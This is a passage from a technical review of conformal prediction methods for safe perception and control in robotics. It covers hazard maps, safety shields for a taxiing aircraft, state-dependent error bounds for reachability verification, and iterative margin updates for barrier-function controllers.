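The added 1 is an upper bound on the new image's unknown loss. If that loss were known, a smaller λ might be enough to bring the average loss over all N+1 images down to α. At that λ, exchangeability makes the expected loss on the new image equal to the expected average, which is at most α. The rule's λ is at least as large, so its expected loss is no higher.

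This bounds the average share of missed pixels, which is a weak indicator of whether a vehicle will enter a hazard. If every image had ten craters of equal size and the map always missed one completely, it would meet a 10 percent limit, but a vehicle could still drive into the missed crater. A vehicle could also enter a hazard that the map does mark, because the planner penalizes such paths but doesn't forbid them.

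Bethell and colleagues tested two conformal versions of a network on images of lunar craters and of water on Earth, and compared them with the same network without calibration. The second version combines calibration with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

| Method | Crater pixels found | Crater precision | Water pixels found | Water precision |
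|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10.4% | 44.6% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Network with dropout | 6.2% | 48.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Conformal risk control | 43.0% | 26.6% | 98.7% | 86.0% |
| Conformal with dropout | 69.3% | 25.7% | 99.7% | 72.9% |

With calibration, the detector found four to six times as many crater pixels as it did without calibration, but about three quarters of the pixels it marked were safe ground, a precision of about 25 percent. With conformal risk control, it still missed 57 percent of the crater pixels on average. That fits the guarantee only if α was about 0.57 or higher, or if the test images differed from the calibration images. Bethell and colleagues don't state the α they used.

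The calibrated maps still made the planner safer. In one crater environment, planners trained on the uncalibrated maps spent about a third of their training time inside real craters, compared with a fifth for conformal risk control and close to zero for the version with dropout. All four planners learned to reach the goal almost every time, so the false alarms did little harm in these environments.

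Bethell and colleagues conclude that COPPOL is robust to distribution shift, but they tested this only by adding random noise to the distances the planner received, such as the distance to the nearest marked hazard. They did not change the satellite images or the hazard map. The calibrated planners stayed further from the craters under this noise, as one would expect from a wider margin. Testing the conformal guarantee would require images unlike those in the calibration set, such as images of craters under a lower sun.

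## Perception error bounds used by shields and verifiers

The walking robot's planner used a conformal threshold as a margin of space around each chair. An engineer can also pass a perception bound to a formal method, a program that analyzes every outcome a model of the system allows. A *shield* does this during operation and blocks actions that are too dangerous according to the model. A *verifier* runs before deployment and computes all the states the system could reach. Both need either the system's exact state or a bound on the error in the state estimate.

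### A shield that works on sets of states

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) presents a shield for an aircraft that taxis by camera. The model has 15 states, formed by dividing the aircraft's sideways position into five bands and its heading into three. At each step the controller commands the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft obeys with probability 0.9 and takes each of the other two actions with probability 0.05, because of wind or actuator errors. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far to one side.

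The design starts from an ordinary shield, which assumes the state is known. For each state and action, a model checker computes the chance of failure within a few steps if the controller takes that action now and makes the best possible choices afterwards. The shield allows the action if this chance is at most a limit λ.

The perception network then gets a conformal threshold on a nonconformity score, which can be one minus the probability the network gives to the true state. In operation, the network returns every state whose score would be at or below the threshold, and this set contains the true state with probability at least 1−α. The conformal shield allows an action only if the ordinary shield allows it in every state in the set.

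The table applies the taxiing model to four states on the left of the taxiway, with a one-step lookahead and λ = 0.2.

| State | Chance of failure: straight | Left | Right | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly left, pointing straight | 0% | 0% | 0% | All three |
| Far left, pointing left | 95% | 95% | 10% | Right |
| Far left, pointing straight | 5% | 90% | 5% | Straight, right |
| Far left, pointing right | 5% | 5% | 90% | Straight, left |

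Suppose the aircraft is far left and pointing straight, but the network's top prediction puts it only slightly left. A shield that used only this prediction would allow a left turn, which has a 90 percent chance of ending in failure. If the conformal set contains both states, the conformal shield allows the aircraft only to go straight or turn right.

Suppose the network predicts with high confidence that the aircraft is far left, but its confidence is split among the possible headings. The set then contains the last three states in the table, and no action is allowed in all three. Scarbro and colleagues call this being *stuck*. A real aircraft would need a fallback, such as stopping or alerting an operator, which they leave out of scope.

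### Safe steps and safe runs

The shield is meant to guarantee that at each step, with probability at least 1−α, any action it allows has a failure chance of at most λ in the true state, assuming perfect perception from then on. This would follow from coverage, because an action that passes the test in every state of the set also passes it in the true state whenever the set contains that state.

Scarbro and colleagues present this guarantee as a goal, not a theorem. They expect the calibration images to come from an unshielded system that takes random actions, but a shielded aircraft will visit the 15 states in different proportions. They suggest recalibrating repeatedly with the shield on, though each round can change which states the system visits, as with the walking robot's boxes. They leave open whether this would ever establish the guarantee.

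Even without distribution shift, the miss rate on the images where the aircraft acts can exceed α, because coverage is an average over all images, including those for which the shield allows no action. Suppose α = 0.05 and the shield allows no action on 20 percent of images, whose large prediction sets always contain the true state. All the misses then fall among the 80 percent of images on which the aircraft acts, where the miss rate can be as high as 6.25 percent.

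The paper does prove a theorem about whole runs, but it assumes perfect perception. If the aircraft starts in a state with at least one allowed action and never gets stuck, its chance of failing within m steps is at most

1 − (1−λ)^m.

Each allowed action keeps the system safe with probability at least 1−λ, so the probability of staying safe for m steps is at least (1−λ)^m. Making the shield look further ahead doesn't improve this bound, because the lookahead is based on the best possible later choices, while the real controller may take another permitted risk at every step. At λ = 0.1, the upper bound on the probability of failure reaches 96 percent after 30 steps.

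Extending the theorem to imperfect perception would require calibration data that match shielded operation, in addition to the safe start and the absence of stuck states. A union bound then limits the chance that any of the m sets misses the true state to mα. Until the first miss, the aircraft takes only actions that the ordinary shield would allow, so its total chance of failure is at most mα + 1 − (1−λ)^m. Keeping this bound to 6 percent over 30 steps requires α and λ of about 0.001 each. That is impossible in the taxiing model because even the best action at the far left has a 5 percent chance of failure, so the shield would allow no action there. Scarbro and colleagues leave a whole-run guarantee for imperfect perception to future work.

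### Results on the simulated taxiway

Scarbro and colleagues used a small wheeled robot in a simulator in place of the aircraft. They placed it at random on a taxiway and collected 5,500 images, then used 60 percent for training, 10 percent for validation, 15 percent (825 images) for calibration and 15 percent for testing. At the smallest α they tried, 0.005, the threshold is the 822nd smallest calibration score, with only three scores above it.

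They tested the shield with a model checker instead of driving the robot under it. They counted how often each true state in the test images produced each set, and the model checker used these frequencies to compute the chances of failing, getting stuck and finishing for runs of up to 30 steps. The baseline used an ordinary shield and the network's single top prediction.

The conformal shield generally made failure less likely. At α = 0.05 it seldom got stuck, and it finished more runs than the baseline. At α = 0.01 and 0.005 the sets were larger, so the aircraft often got stuck and finished fewer runs. Part of the drop in failures at these levels comes from runs that end early. Lowering λ also made the aircraft get stuck more often.

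These probabilities rest on the assumption that each perception error depends only on the current state, so they do not account for streaks of related errors, which could be more dangerous than isolated ones.

Two members of the team, Scarbro and Mangal, later built a shield without conformal sets in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), partly because a change of controller can break exchangeability. They note that a new controller changes how often the system visits each state, but not how likely the network is to give a certain output in that state. They therefore estimate a separate confidence interval for the probability of each output in each state. The shield tracks all beliefs about the current state that are consistent with these intervals and the observations so far. It allows an action only if, under every such belief, the ordinary shield would allow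 it with probability at least β.

The resulting guarantee covers whole runs and doesn't depend on the proportions of states in the calibration data. If each action allowed by the ordinary shield keeps the system safe with probability γ, a run of H steps is safe with probability at least (βγ)^H, at a chosen confidence level over the data. This bound falls quickly as runs get longer, reaching 36 percent after 20 steps when β = 0.95 and γ = 1.

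In a simulated taxiing task of that length, this shield failed in 25.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 21.5 percent, at the setting with the fewest failures. A version that tracked a single belief, based on point estimates, failed in 35.5 percent and got stuck in 15.5 percent. The intervals account for limited data but not for fog or a dirty lens, which would change the likelihoods.

### One error interval for every state

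The simplest error bound to give a formal method is a single number that applies in every state. Yang, Pappas and colleagues computed such a bound for a simulated one-tenth-scale car with a laser scanner in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (2023). They calibrated separately at each point of a grid of states, took the largest threshold and added an allowance for the states between grid points. A controller that used this bound kept the car safe in 93 of 100 runs, compared with 16 for the same kind of controller without it. The formal guarantee was much weaker, with a safety probability of (1−α)^m over m updates of the control command. With their α of 0.25, that probability falls below 6 percent after ten updates.

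A single bound is especially problematic in *reachability analysis*, the technique behind many verifiers. The verifier begins with the set of all possible starting states. For every state in the set and every perception error in the interval, it computes the controller's command and the system's next state. This gives the set of possible states after one step, and the verifier repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, a run whose errors stay in the interval can't become unsafe.

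Suppose a robot starts up to 100 centimetres from a centre line and at every step moves half the estimated distance towards it. If a verifier assumes that the estimate can be off by up to 20 centimetres anywhere, the greatest distance it calculates shrinks from 100 centimetres to 60, 40 and 30, but never below 20. For the same robot, a more detailed bound might allow errors of up to 20 centimetres only when the robot is more than 50 centimetres from the line, and at most 2 centimetres closer in. The greatest distance then shrinks from 100 centimetres to 60, 40, 21 and 11.5, and approaches 2. The verifier can therefore show that the robot ends up within 10 centimetres of the line with the second bound, but not with the first.

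One remedy is to let the bound vary with time, as Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues do by optimising it for each time step. But perception errors often depend more on where a system is than on when it gets there. For example, laser beams reflect badly at certain angles to a wall, and a system may reach those angles at different times in different runs. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) therefore let the bound vary with the system's state.

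### Dividing the state space

Waite and colleagues divide the states into M regions and give each region its own error bound. A run's score for a region is the largest perception error that occurs while the run is inside that region. The region's bound is the conformal threshold of these scores at a permitted failure rate of α/M.

More regions let the bounds follow the errors more closely, but each region then gets a smaller share of α. With seven regions and α = 0.05, each region's bound may fail at a rate of 0.7 percent and needs at least 139 calibration runs. With 1,500 runs, the threshold is the 1,491st smallest score.

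The boundaries are harder to choose. Computing the reachable sets for every possible division would take too long, so Waite and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the error bounds at all the states the runs visited, with extra weight on frequently visited regions, which is quick to calculate. The better of their two versions also gives more weight to early steps, because an early error has more time to grow. This weight falls by a tenth with every step.

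A genetic algorithm searches for boundaries that make this sum small. A second paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), starts the search with 1,000 random sets of cuts. In each of 100 generations, the algorithm keeps the better half and replaces the rest by mixing cuts from pairs of survivors and moving some cuts at random. This version can cut along several dimensions at once and chooses a separate failure rate αᵢ for each region, with the αᵢ adding up to α. Allowing a higher failure rate in a region with a few very large errors can make its bound much smaller, while a stricter rate in regions with uniformly small errors increases their bounds only slightly.

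### How the two guarantees combine

The statistical guarantee is that errors in region i exceed their bound in at most a fraction αᵢ of runs. By a union bound, the chance that at least one error in a run exceeds its region's bound is at most α₁ + … + α_M = α.

The symbolic part contains no probability. The verifier computes sets that contain every run whose errors stay within the bounds, so a run can leave the sets only if at least one error exceeds its bound. Hence

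P(the state is in the computed set at every step) ≥ 1−α.

If the sets avoid all unsafe states, the run is safe with probability at least 1−α. The scores already cover the whole run, so unlike the taxiing shield's whole-run bound, this one doesn't multiply together a factor for each step.

The calculation requires a correct model of how the system moves. The starting states must also come from the same distribution as in calibration, even though the verifier checks all of them. A car that always started in the least favourable place could exceed its error bounds far more often than a fraction α of the time.

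Using more regions also usually makes the calculation longer. When a reachable set straddles two regions, the verifier has to follow two branches, each with its own error bound, and these can split again at later steps.

### From the mountain car to the racing car

In the mountain-car problem, a car with a weak engine has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. One neural network estimates the car's position from an image, and a second sets the thrust using that estimate and the car's true speed. Waite and colleagues collected 4,000 runs with blurred images, which the perception network had not been trained on, and kept half of the runs for testing.

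With a single bound for all states, the widest reachable set over 90 steps was 0.939 units wide, more than half the length of the 1.8-unit track. The time-based method reduced this to 0.225. Seven optimised regions reduced it to 0.115, but the calculation took about five times as long as with the time-based bounds. The position of the cuts between regions mattered a great deal. Seven equal regions gave 0.203, and five equal regions gave 0.520, much worse than the 0.230 from four.

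The calibration and test runs had the same blur, so it did not affect the rank argument. Waite and colleagues present the blur as a test of distribution shift, but the shift is between the network's training images and the calibration runs.

Geng and colleagues repeated the mountain-car study and added a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses a laser scanner to take a corner. Its largest errors occur near the corner. The table shows each method's best result, judged by the total size of the reachable sets. This size is a sum of widths for the mountain car and an area for the racing car. Coverage is the share of 2,000 test runs in which every error stayed within the bounds, and the target was 95 percent.

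| System and bounds | Total size of reachable sets | Test coverage | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain car, time-based | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, time-based | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

Regional bounds reduced the total by a fifth for the mountain car but had little effect for the racing car, where the verified distance to the nearest wall rose from 19.8 to 21.0 centimetres. Part of the benefit was lost because coverage exceeded the target, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the union bound over regions. Letting the failure rate vary by region made little difference for either car.

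The racing car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, so even a small uncertainty about the car's position can split the calculation into a branch for each direction. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches once their number passes a limit. Lowering the limit from 500 to 100 cut the calculation time from 336 to 109 hours and left the verified distance to the wall unchanged. At a limit of 25, the calculation took 49 hours, but the verified distance fell to 9 centimetres.

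### Separate runs for choosing regions

The genetic algorithm tries tens of thousands of divisions and keeps the one with the lowest bounds. If the same runs then set the final thresholds, the rank argument fails, as it does when an engineer uses the calibration set to choose between two networks.

For example, with 19 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and coverage averages 95 percent. Suppose an engineer tries ten equally good scoring methods that give unrelated scores, and keeps the one whose threshold covers the smallest share of new runs. Average coverage then drops to about 86 percent, which makes the failure rate nearly three times the permitted 5 percent. The engineer usually can't see that share directly, but picking the lowest of ten comparable thresholds has the same effect. The loss shrinks with more calibration runs and grows with more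 alternatives.

Both papers avoid this by splitting the calibration data. In the mountain-car studies, 500 runs determine the regions and another 1,500 set the thresholds. For the racing car, each step uses 1,000 runs. Geng and colleagues also use the first group of runs to choose the regional failure rates. The provisional thresholds from the search are discarded. The equal-sized regions in the first study required no tuning, so all 2,000 runs could be used to set their thresholds.

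An engineer who computes reachable sets for two through seven regions and keeps the smallest set has again used the final thresholds to make a choice, so the guarantee is no longer exact. The effect is probably small with half a dozen alternatives and 1,500 runs, and the best mountain-car result reached 95.2 percent on test runs not used for tuning. The engineer can restore the exact guarantee by calibrating the chosen division again on fresh runs.

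### When the controller visits other states

The bounds in these two papers do not cause closed-loop shift by themselves, because only the verifier uses them and the controller drives the same way whatever their size. Shift arises if verification fails and an engineer changes the controller in response. Waite and colleagues require calibration runs from the controller being verified, and they leave the use of data from other controllers to future work.

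If the new controller merely enters some regions in more of its runs, the effect depends on how the calibration treated runs that never entered a region. Suppose one run in ten enters a region whose permitted failure rate is 1 percent. If the calibration counted the other nine as runs with no error, the error could exceed the bound in a tenth of the runs that do enter. A new controller that entered the region on every run could then raise the failure rate there from 1 to 10 percent. Geng and colleagues score only the runs that enter the region, so the bound holds for 99 percent of them, however many runs enter. The overall guarantee also survives, because the union bound allows for every run entering every region.

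The guarantee may not hold if the visits themselves change. Suppose each image taken in a region has a 0.1 percent chance of an error above the bound, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such error is about 0.5 percent in a visit with five images, but about 2 percent if a slower car takes 20 images there. The new controller might also stay in a part of the region where errors are larger. If dᵢ is the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions for visits to region i, the failure rate for the whole run can rise from α to as much as α + d₁ + … + d_M.

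Geng and colleagues merge each region that no run entered during the search with the neighbouring region that has the lowest bound. This matters little for the original controller, which rarely or never enters such regions. If another controller does enter them, the bound applied there comes from errors measured in a different region, chosen because its bound was lowest.

How well the bounds carry over to other controllers also depends on the sensor. In the first mountain-car study, the blur follows a fixed formula, so the perception error depends only on the car's position, and a bound for a narrow region should hold for almost any controller that passes through it. The racing car estimates its position by combining each laser scan with earlier ones, so its error at a given spot depends on the route it took to get there. Dividing the track by position can't capture that dependence.

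## Model-error bounds that change the controller they protect

Only a verifier used the racing car's error bounds. When a controller uses such a bound to choose its commands, changing the bound causes closed-loop shift. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) address this problem for controllers that rely on a learned model of a machine's motion. They calculate how much the model's errors could grow when the controller changes, and add that amount to the conformal threshold.

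### A margin for model error

The model f̂(x,u) predicts how fast the state x changes under a command u. The model error is the difference between the true rate of change and this prediction.

A *control barrier function* h keeps the state in a safe set. It is positive inside the set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The controller may let h fall no faster than γh, where γ is a constant, so the robot has to slow down as it approaches the wall and never passes through it.

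A controller can use a *control Lyapunov function* V to drive the state to a goal. V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. The controller must make V fall at a rate of at least cV, where c is another constant, so V shrinks exponentially.

The controller can only predict these rates from its model. If the model error is never larger than r, it can change the rate of h by at most r times the steepness of h, written ‖∇h‖. The same goes for V. Both constraints therefore get a margin:

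barrier: ∇h · f̂(x,u) + γh ≥ r‖∇h‖

Lyapunov: ∇V · f̂(x,u) + cV ≤ −r‖∇V‖.

Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from the wall and γ is 1 per second. With a perfect model, it may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. With r = 0.2 metres per second, it may only choose commands for which the model predicts an approach speed of at most 0.3 metres per second. Among the commands that satisfy the barrier constraint, the controller picks the one closest to the command it would have chosen without the constraint.

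The Lyapunov constraint is too strict very close to the goal. Even there, the model must predict motion down the bowl-shaped Lyapunov function at a speed above r, so the command has to change abruptly as the state crosses the goal. The paper's stability theorem requires a continuous controller, which cannot satisfy the constraint all the way to the goal if r is above zero. The constraint can still guarantee that the state reaches a small region around the goal.

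### How the margin undermines itself

Hsu and Tsukamoto proposed setting the margin r by split conformal prediction, using the largest model error in each run as the score. The guarantee holds if the calibration runs come from the controller that uses the resulting margin. But that controller can't be built until the margin is known, and the margin depends on the model errors along the trajectories that controller produces.

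Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which this circle turns a safe system into one that always fails. The system has one coordinate, x, and is safe as long as x is not negative. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1+x)u, so commands work in reverse, as with the spacecraft's actuator. Runs start between 0 and 1 and last two seconds. During calibration the controller always commands −0.3, which happens to move x away from the boundary. Every run is safe, and the 90th percentile of the model errors is 1.34.

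With this margin and γ = 0.5, the barrier constraint requires a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x. At x = 0.5 the controller therefore commands 1.09. The model predicts that this will move x further into the safe set, but x moves towards the boundary at 1.63 per second, so the model error is 2.72, about twice the threshold. Every run exceeds the threshold immediately and leaves the safe set within 1.2 seconds. A larger margin would not help, because each unit added to the margin adds at least two units to the initial error.

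### Updating the controller in episodes

The remedy changes the margin in rounds, called episodes.

1. Run the current controller, which has margin r, from n random starting states. Record the largest model error in each run.
2. Compute the conformal threshold q of these scores, at a stricter level that guards against an unlucky calibration set.
3. Bound how much any run's score could grow if the margin changed from r to a new value r′. Call this allowance M.
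4. Find the smallest r′ that is at least q + M, deploy the controller with that margin, and start again.

The allowance depends on r′, so the third and fourth steps have to be solved together. The key assumption is that, from any starting state, changing the margin from r to r′ changes the run's score by at most κ|r′ − r|. The sensitivity constant κ is the product of two bounds, one on how much the commands change per unit change in margin and one on how much the largest model error changes per unit change in command.

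The proof compares two runs from the same random starting state, one under each controller. If the old controller's score is at most q, the new controller's score is at most q + M, which is at most r′. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration set, the new controller's score is therefore at most r′ for at least a fraction 1−α of starting states. In the new controller's runs from those states, the margin is large enough for the true system, so the barrier constraint keeps the state in the safe set. Gendler and colleagues developed adversarially robust conformal prediction for inputs that an attacker has altered by a limited amount, and the proof adapts it by treating the change of controller as the attack.

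The allowance covers only the shift that the controller causes, so the distribution of starting states and the machine itself must stay the same. *When Environments Shift* (2026) considers outside changes such as denser traffic or poorer visibility, which κ does not measure.

The guarantee also applies to one episode at a time. With δ = 0.05, a union bound over 20 episodes gives no assurance that all 20 calibration sets were good. For 95 percent confidence that they all were, the bound requires δ = 0.0025.

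### One update with numbers

When κ is below 1, the smallest margin that satisfies r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r| is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is below r, and r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) otherwise.

In one of the paper's experiments, a robot in a maze starts with a margin of 2.75, and κ is 0.3. Suppose the first calibration gives a threshold of 2.246, which is the margin the paper reports for a version that calibrates only once. The new margin is (2.246 + 0.3 × 2.75)/1.3 = 2.362. This is 0.388 below the starting margin, so scores may grow by 0.3 × 0.388 = 0.116. Adding that growth to the threshold gives 2.362, which equals the new margin.

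Suppose the next calibration gives a threshold of 2.375, slightly above the current margin. The margin must then grow to (2.375 − 0.709)/0.7 = 2.381. The extra 0.006 allows for errors that increasing the margin may cause.

If κ is 1 or more, the margin can still shrink but never grow, because each unit added to it could increase the errors by at least a unit.

Ideally the margin settles at a value r* that equals the 1−α quantile of the errors under the controller that uses r* as its margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each episode multiplies the distance to r* by at most 2κ/(1−κ), apart from a term for errors in estimating the quantile. This factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3, and at κ = 0.3 it is 6/7. If these estimation errors stay below C, the margin ends up within C/(1−3κ) of r*, which is ten times C at κ = 0.3. For κ between 1/3 and 1, the guarantee for each episode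 still holds, but the theorem doesn't show that the margin will settle.

### Results in a maze, on a pendulum and in flight

The maze has 17 round obstacles, and the robot's model leaves out a swirling disturbance that gets stronger near them. Each of 20 episodes used 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The "naive" version recalibrates in every episode but adds no allowance.

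| Method | Final margin | Runs with errors within the margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrate once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Naive recalibration | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibration with allowance | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The calibrate-once result shows closed-loop shift clearly. The threshold came from runs with a larger margin, and when the controller used that threshold, a third of runs had errors above it. None of those runs was unsafe, however. The barrier constraint assumes that the whole error points straight at the obstacle, which seldom happens. The experiment therefore supports the coverage guarantee but does not show that safety required the allowance.

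The allowance also can't explain most of the 99.8 percent, because it shrinks to zero as the margin settles. The stricter calibration level is a better explanation. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a version of Vovk's shortcut, which with 200 runs selects the 198th smallest score and gives an average coverage of about 98.5 percent. The exact Beta law would allow the 188th. A naive margin set at the same strict level should reach about 98 percent once it stops moving. The naive margin reached only 87.2 percent, which suggests that it was still moving or that its level was less strict.

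In the second experiment, a controller had to balance a pendulum. All three versions with a margin ended between 0.527 and 0.529 and were stable in every test run, while the version without a margin was stable in 36 percent of runs. Closed-loop shift hardly matters in this system, which Hsu and Tsukamoto had chosen to demonstrate calibrating once.

The third experiment used a simulated quadcopter that had to fly through a corridor of columns. With its initial margin of 2, it tried to go around the columns. With the calibrate-once margin of 0.671, it tried the corridor but got stuck because the margin was still too large. Repeated updates reduced the margin enough for it to get through. Here a larger margin increased the errors because it made the quadcopter brake sharply, and the model left out damping. Calibrating once therefore produced a margin that was too large, whereas in the maze the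 margin was too small.

### Pedestrians who react to the car

The same group had first used this method in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), for a car that plans its path around a pedestrian. The car stays clear of a tube around the pedestrian's predicted path. A run's score is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the conformal threshold sets the tube's radius. A wider tube keeps the car further away, which changes how the pedestrian reacts, so the old prediction errors no longer apply.

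To bound the change, they compare how the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, would respond to two plans. They assume that the pedestrian's next position changes by at most the sum of fixed multiples of the changes in the pedestrian's position, the car's position and the car's command. These differences compound from step to step, which gives a constant β such that if no command changes by more than Δu, no point on the pedestrian's path moves by more than βΔu. The prediction stays the same, so the score grows by at most βΔu, and the tube's new radius must be at least q + βΔu.

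An ordinary threshold would be valid only for the plan that produced the data. With the allowance, the guarantee already holds on the first run of the new plan. The method needs a starting radius known to be safe, and this radius can be very large. The planner can then find each new radius by trying candidates and replanning for each one, or by using the quicker formula with κ.

In the simulation, the predictor assumed the pedestrian walked in a straight line, but the simulated pedestrian also moved away from the car at up to 1 metre per second. Each episode used 1,000 runs. The tube's radius and the cost of the car's path settled within a few episodes, and coverage and safety met the 90 percent target throughout.

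Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, take a simpler approach to the same problem. They recalibrate after each change of controller, with no allowance, until the threshold stops changing. In simulations with two and three agents, this raised success rates by up to 9.6 percent over other conformal methods. Their guarantee covers only the final controller, but for convergence the sensitivity product only needs to be below 1 instead of below 1/3.

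That product includes the sensitivity of the conformal threshold to changes in the distribution of runs, which they argue is at most 1 under mild assumptions. That bound can fail badly for the measure they use, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 90.5 percent of scores are 1 and the rest are 5, so the 90 percent quantile is 1. If one percent of runs move from 1 to 5, the average distance moved is only 0.04, but the quantile jumps by 4. The allowance method avoids this by limiting the change in every run, so the quantile can't move by more than that limit.

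### Finding the sensitivity constant

The formulas that limit every run give bounds that grow exponentially with the length of the run. Suppose the car always stays at least 0.8 metres from the simulated pedestrian. If the car's commands change by up to 1 metre per second, the formula gives a bound of 0.22 metres on the change in the pedestrian's position over five steps of 0.1 seconds, and about 190 metres over 50 steps. Yet the pedestrian's reaction never exceeds 1 metre per second, so two reactions can't lead to positions more than 10 metres apart after those 50 steps, which last five seconds.

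The formula for the maze is just as loose. Away from obstacles, the robot's speed is 0.6 times its distance from the goal, so runs get closer together as they approach it. The formula uses only the size of this effect, not its direction, and so allows for the possibility that runs could move apart by a factor of e^(0.6×12), or more than 1,300, over the 12-second run. This makes κ at least several hundred, not 0.3. With κ = 300, the first update would reduce the margin only from 2.75 to 2.748.

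The experiments therefore don't use rigorous values of κ. The 2026 paper lists κ as a setting for each experiment, with values of 0.3 for the maze, 0.6 for the quadcopter and 0.8 for the pendulum. In the 2025 paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments sometimes violate the condition κ < 1. They estimate κ by measuring the effects of small changes to the plan and the radius, then treat it as "a tunable parameter to improve performance".

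They also suggested in 2026 that an engineer could estimate an upper bound on the sensitivity from calibration data and accept slightly lower overall confidence. Keslin (2026) points out in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that a constant of this kind is the steepest slope anywhere, and a steeper stretch may always lie between the sampled points. Samples alone can therefore give a lower limit on the constant, but an upper limit needs a further assumption, such as a bound on how quickly the slope changes. In a maze, the worst case may be very rare. For example, a robot that starts almost exactly in line with an obstacle may pass it on the left with one margin and on the right with another, and then meet quite different disturbances.

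Underestimating κ makes the new margin too small. In the worked example, the margin fell from 2.75 to 2.362 on the assumption that κ was 0.3. If κ were actually 0.6, errors that had been at the threshold could rise to 2.479, which is 0.116 above the new margin. In the maze results, final margins of 2.246 and 2.380 differed by only 0.134, but their coverage was 66.8 and 99.8 percent. This suggests that a shortfall of 0.116 could make errors exceed the margin far more often than the permitted 10 percent of the time.

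The next calibration would reveal the mistake, because it measures errors under the new controller. Once the margin stops changing, κ no longer matters. An engineer who can test controllers safely, for instance in a realistic simulator, can therefore avoid κ by fixing a margin, calibrating the controller that uses it, and accepting the controller if the threshold is no larger than the margin. If they plan to try several margins, they have to divide δ among the attempts.

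### A separate allowance for each region

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, also plan a car's path among reacting pedestrians, but they calibrate in advance for any controller. They divide the possible situations, each consisting of the current positions and the car's planned commands, into regions. Within a region, they assume that the distribution of prediction errors changes by at most L in total variation per unit of distance between situations. In a region of diameter D, a new controller can therefore shift the error distribution by at most LD, whichever of the region's situations it leads to. For a target failure rate of α, they calibrate each region at α − LD. With α = 0.15 and LD = 0.05, for example, they set the threshold for a 10 percent failure rate. If LD reaches α, the region is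 too large and must be divided further.

This approach works better for occasional sudden reactions. Suppose a small change in the car's speed makes 2 percent of pedestrians cross instead of waiting. Their paths change by metres, so an allowance that must cover every run would widen the tube by metres, but the change in total variation is only two percentage points. The approach works worse for errors that are almost deterministic. If an error changes smoothly from 1.00 to 1.01 metres with hardly any randomness, an extra centimetre covers it, but the total variation distance can be close to 1.

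Wang and colleagues acknowledge that L can be very large where a pedestrian switches abruptly from yielding to crossing. They suggest estimating it from data or deriving it from physical limits, but an estimate from data has the same weakness as one for κ. Small regions also require a lot of data, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The experiments used 200,000 calibration examples. These examples are not independent if they come from overlapping stretches of the same runs, as the paper suggests they can. The guarantee covers each time step separately, not the whole drive.

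In simulated crossings with one, five and nine pedestrians, the car succeeded in at least 99.5 percent of 200 test runs. With the simpler of two vehicle models, an adaptive method that adjusts its bounds after observing errors succeeded in 92.5 to 97 percent of runs and drove more slowly. Planning took about 100 milliseconds, the car's entire control period.

They also varied the assumed L while keeping the regions fixed. With L = 0, which is ordinary conformal prediction within each region, about 3.5 percent of runs ended in a collision. Increasing L widened the error bounds and reduced collisions to about 0.3 percent of runs, but made the driving more cautious.

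## Reweighting old data for new policies and unfamiliar states

The weighted recovery deadline relied on a table showing how much more often each type of fault would occur in flight than in calibration. Most robots have no such table, so an engineer who changes a robot's controller or sends it somewhere new has to get the weight for each calibration run another way.

The method works well when the weights are right. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* and tested it on NASA measurements of the noise from wing sections. They resampled the test data to make some conditions more common, and the coverage of an unweighted threshold designed for 90 percent fell to 82.2 percent. Weights taken from the resampling rule brought coverage back to 90.8 percent, though it varied more from one calibration set to the next.

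### A policy that supplies its own weights

If only the controller changes, the engineer may know the weights exactly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe policy whose failure rate is acceptable and a new policy that should perform better but is untried. A *policy* here gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The *likelihood ratio* of an action is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe one. The paper assumes that the situations, and the world's response to each action, don't depend on which policy is running. Their probabilities therefore cancel, and the weight is the likelihood ratio.

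Suppose the warehouse robot decides at the start of each run whether to drive slowly or fast. The safe policy chooses fast in 10 percent of runs and the new one in 80 percent. A fast run in the old data then has weight 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a slow one 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22.

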